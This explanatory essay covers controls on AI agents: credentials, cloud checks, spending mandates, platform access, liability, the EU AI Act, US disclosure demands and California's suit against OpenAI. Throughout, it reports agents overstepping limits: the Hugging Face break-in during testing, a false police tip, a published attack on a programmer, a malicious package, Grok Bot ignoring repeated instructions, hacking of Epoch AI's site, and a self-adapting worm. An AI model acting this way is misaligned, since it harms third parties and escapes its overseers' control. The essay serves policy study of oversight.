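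Some defences work without identifying anyone. The messaging app Signal has blocked screenshots to keep agents on people's phones from reading private conversations. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that a Meta employee discovered Muse was reading their Signal messages when it reminded them to answer one. Meta called such cases isolated. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called the fix incomplete because an agent might still find the messages in the device's files.

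### Personhood credentials

A platform could ask for proof that each account belongs to a real person, instead of labelling agents. An issuer, such as a government office, would check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and then give her one to keep on her phone. When she opened an account, her phone would prove that she held a valid credential without revealing which one. It would also give the platform a code that was always the same for her there but different on every other platform. The platform could use the code to stop her from opening a second account, but not to track her on other platforms.

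Requiring a credential for each account would make large networks of fake accounts expensive. IntelEye, the Israeli company whose agents commented on posts before an election, said it had bought 10,000 accounts. If people rented out their credentials for a hypothetical $20 each, the company would have had to pay another $200,000. The Iran-linked network that Meta removed had only 35 accounts, so it would have paid $700. Credentials would therefore have hindered IntelEye's campaign, which its owner said had little success, much more than the Iran-linked one, which had about 79,400 followers. The Iran-linked campaign would still have needed 35 people willing to rent out their credentials, and any of them might have revealed the scheme.

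A credential also shows only that a person opened an account, and that person can let an agent write every post.

The risk to privacy depends on the scheme's design and on who runs it. The issuer knows who has applied. In a badly designed scheme, the issuer and a website could combine their records to find out who is behind an anonymous account, which might endanger a dissident or an employee reporting misconduct. Even a well-designed scheme can exclude people without documents, as ordinary identity checks do. Websites might also start asking for credentials from people who only want to read.

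### Cloud companies

Cloud companies can check who is renting a server, as banks check who is opening an account. This makes it harder for an agent to rent a server without a person's help, and easier to stop the agent. If fifty copies of it run under one customer's name, the company can shut them all down at once. Somebody would have to find the copies one at a time if they paid in cryptocurrency for servers from a dozen suppliers that don't check identities.

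In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The Biden administration left office a year later without adopting the rule. It would not have covered American customers or people using their own machines.

Identity checks by cloud companies would not have prevented the break-ins during security tests, because no cloud company would have turned away OpenAI or Anthropic as a customer. They might have helped Hugging Face learn sooner whose agents had attacked it, but the attack lasted only about two and a half days, so there was little time to cut it short. They could also have revealed who ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, if its operator had rented the machine it ran on. Shambaugh would still have needed a court or the cloud company to give him the name.

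### Spending mandates

A payment firm can refuse to pay unless an agent presents a spending mandate, which records what a named person has authorised the agent to buy. The volunteer might sign one that allows her agent to spend up to £60 on hall hire before Saturday. The firm would check each payment against the mandate, refuse any outside it and record those it allows. The prepaid card she considered limits how much she can lose, but a mandate can also limit what the agent buys and show the hall that she agreed to pay.

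Gong uses the term "Know Your Agent" for checks on software agents equivalent to a bank's checks on its customers. In his account, a person or institution remains legally responsible even when software chooses the purchase. Anyone investigating a payment needs to know who authorised it, under what limits, and whether the seller delivered.

Long chains of purchases are harder to check. Suppose the volunteer's agent pays £5 to another agent that promises to find a hall, and that agent passes her contact details to a data broker. The £5 payment was within her mandate, but she never agreed to have her details passed on. Gong therefore thinks it is no longer enough to check whether a person or account was authorised, because every financially significant step has to stay within the mandate.

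Mandates would have made little difference to the best-known cases. Neither Claude's false tip to the police nor MJ Rathbun's published attack on Shambaugh required a payment. Mythos 5 published its malicious package even though it had trouble paying for a phone number. Mandates should do more against fraud and agents that try to fund themselves from their earnings, although they don't bind an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet.

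### Models on private machines

Model suppliers and cloud companies can't cut off an open-weight model on its owner's own computer, but some checks remain:

| Check | Model on a company's servers | Open-weight model on the owner's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier refuses service | Works | Doesn't apply |
| Cloud company closes the account | Works if the agent runs there | Doesn't apply |
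| Platform removes the agent's accounts | Works | Works |
| Payment firm refuses a payment | Works, except for independent wallets | Works, except for independent wallets |
| Court acts against the owner | Works if someone can identify her | Works, but she is often harder to identify |

The agent-run influence campaigns of 2026 used open-weight models, but they needed Instagram, Facebook, X or TikTok to reach anybody. When a platform removes a campaign's network of accounts, it shortens the campaign regardless of which model wrote the posts. But Meta removed the Iran-linked accounts only after tens of thousands of people had followed them.

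A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, can spread without even these services. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available models running locally could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm would not need a social media account or a payment card, so the main defence would be the security of the computers it tried to enter.

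Matias and Zhang consider this demonstration more worrying than the Hugging Face breach, and they want independent incident reporting that covers open models and the agents built on them. Requiring leading developers to report their own incidents would miss a worm like this, because the model's developer may never learn how someone else used it. The worm's victims and security researchers would have to report it.

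### Should platforms be able to shut agents out?

Platforms can use the same controls to block harmful agents and useful ones. On 20 September 2026, people who tried to shop at Amazon through Meta's Muse agent found that Amazon had blocked it. Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would be accessing its site, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that it seemed to store customers' login details. These complaints are reasonable, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to block agents that compare prices, since they may send its customers to competitors.

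Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for deciding when platforms can restrict agents. First, a person entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent. Second, the agent should identify its purpose and the person it acts for, and the platform should disclose how it treats agents. Third, the platform should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means available. A hall could therefore limit each customer to one booking a day, but disliking agents that compare prices wouldn't justify banning the volunteer's agent.

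This argument's weak point is that the same entitlement can have very different effects when software exercises it, as when everyone's assistant books a table at every restaurant. Pattison and colleagues accept that agents can do things no person could, but reply that owners can limit agents to what a person would be able and entitled to do. Under the principle of proportional restriction, the restaurants could also ask for deposits. The principles fit public comments and bug reports less well, because the effort of writing one used to show that the sender cared.

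The main court case on access is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop for its user. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* gives the early history. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity from letting people use the agent on Amazon.

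The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Those servers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that the user was the one accessing the site. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the court also said a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

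The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). At a November hearing on Amazon's amended claims, the district judge suggested that at least one, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, made by 1 December, the judge dismissed some of the claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

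The August ruling is a limited victory for agents. The court confined it to the facts of the case, so a court might rule differently on an agent whose developer's servers contact a shop directly. The ruling also does not give anyone a right to use an agent at a shop. Amazon blocked Muse less than two months later, relying on its Conditions of Use, which bind the shopper and not Meta. A shopper could therefore break her agreement with Amazon because of how Meta designed the agent.

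### Who is liable when an agent oversteps?

Perplexity's users had asked for help with shopping, but responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does something nobody requested, such as breaking into a hall's booking system to cancel a choir practice. The hacking law applies to someone who intentionally gains access. The volunteer could say she didn't intend the break-in, and after the August ruling the developer could argue that it didn't access anything. Both might avoid liability under that law, though the choir could still sue for negligence if either had been careless.

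The security technologist Bruce Schneier prefers a simpler rule. "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue.' It's your dog," he told the Daily Caller News Foundation. He was talking mainly about companies that release agents and then avoid responsibility. His rule would give them a strong reason to be careful, but an agent often has several possible owners. For an OpenClaw agent, these include the person who installed it, the programmers who wrote it, the company that supplied the model and the stranger who wrote one of its skills.

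It may be fairer to hold responsible whoever could have stopped the agent. According to the security company NewCore, two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on its employees' accounts. One employee told the bot four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. Blaming the employee would make little sense, because NewCore says xAI confirmed that customers had no way to switch this behaviour off, though xAI soon added one. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, could have stopped the agent at any time but left it running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh.

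Testers can also be responsible for harm. In October, Trajectory Labs gave agents using Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task, often with instructions to "NEVER stop, NEVER give up". Some had internet access, and agents tried to hack the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that did not know about the first experiment beforehand. Epoch AI then asked testers to get written consent, monitor their models and report problems. The consent rule would have prevented that first experiment, or at least given Epoch AI time to prepare. Legal liability comes too late to prevent the first incident, but it may give other testers a reason to follow such rules.

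### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied in stages since August 2024, and it also covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or because its maker intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent meant to decide who gets a university place would probably be high-risk, while one meant to book halls would not, even if both used the same model and tools.

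The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are the most relevant to cases like the Hugging Face breach because they apply to the companies that develop the models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Gardhouse and colleagues say the code calls for extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, whereas the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious use of agents.

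Work on the Act began before agents were widespread, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that three of its assumptions no longer hold: that regulators can tell where a system begins and ends, that the system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that each company or user in the chain has a clear role. An OpenClaw owner can weaken all three assumptions in an afternoon by installing a stranger's skill and connecting a payment tool. The owner is then running the agent without knowing how the model behaves with that combination of tools, and the model's developer doesn't know what the agent can now do.

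National authorities share responsibility for enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to blur the line between their roles and delay action. They also doubt that governments have enough technical staff. Occasional inspections work less well for agents than for products that stay the same, because an agent may gain new tools between inspections.

### The US demand for immediate disclosure

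President Trump's administration created the Super Intelligence Force in autumn 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. On 9 October, after Anthropic reported that its models had misused government websites, the Force's leaders demanded that AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. They called this process "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders did not say how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties companies might face.

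With immediate disclosure, the Philadelphia police would have learned of the false tip only 9 or 10 days sooner. Anthropic had already taken 72 days to find it, so better monitoring would have saved far more time.

The Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing the system through which companies will report incidents. On 16 October, three federal agencies published advice on preparing for incidents, but following it is voluntary, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

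In November the White House task force urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg. Geller, however, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for the companies hit by such attacks. Protecting victims encourages them to come forward without excusing whoever caused the attack. If the relief instead covered the company whose agents carried out the attack, it might produce more reports but would also weaken that company's incentive to be careful.

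The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and recommend which to pursue first. This could make existing laws more effective, but it adds no new duties for developers.

The White House also has a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. So far the companies have only promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a report from early December. An independent committee that will judge their compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Auditors could prevent a break-in by examining a test environment before a company uses it, whereas an incident report can only help people respond to one.

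### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. California brought this case alone. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to its users, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a group of states demanding more openness about the breach, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

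Bonta argues that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading people about its safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also argues that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

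OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Anthropic's incidents support the first point, but a company can still be careless even if the whole industry has the same fault. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would together pay $400,000. The total would be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, each misled customer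 as a separate violation.

An order requiring OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests properly could do more than the penalties to prevent another breach. But someone would have to check that OpenAI obeyed it, and OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases Bonta cites.
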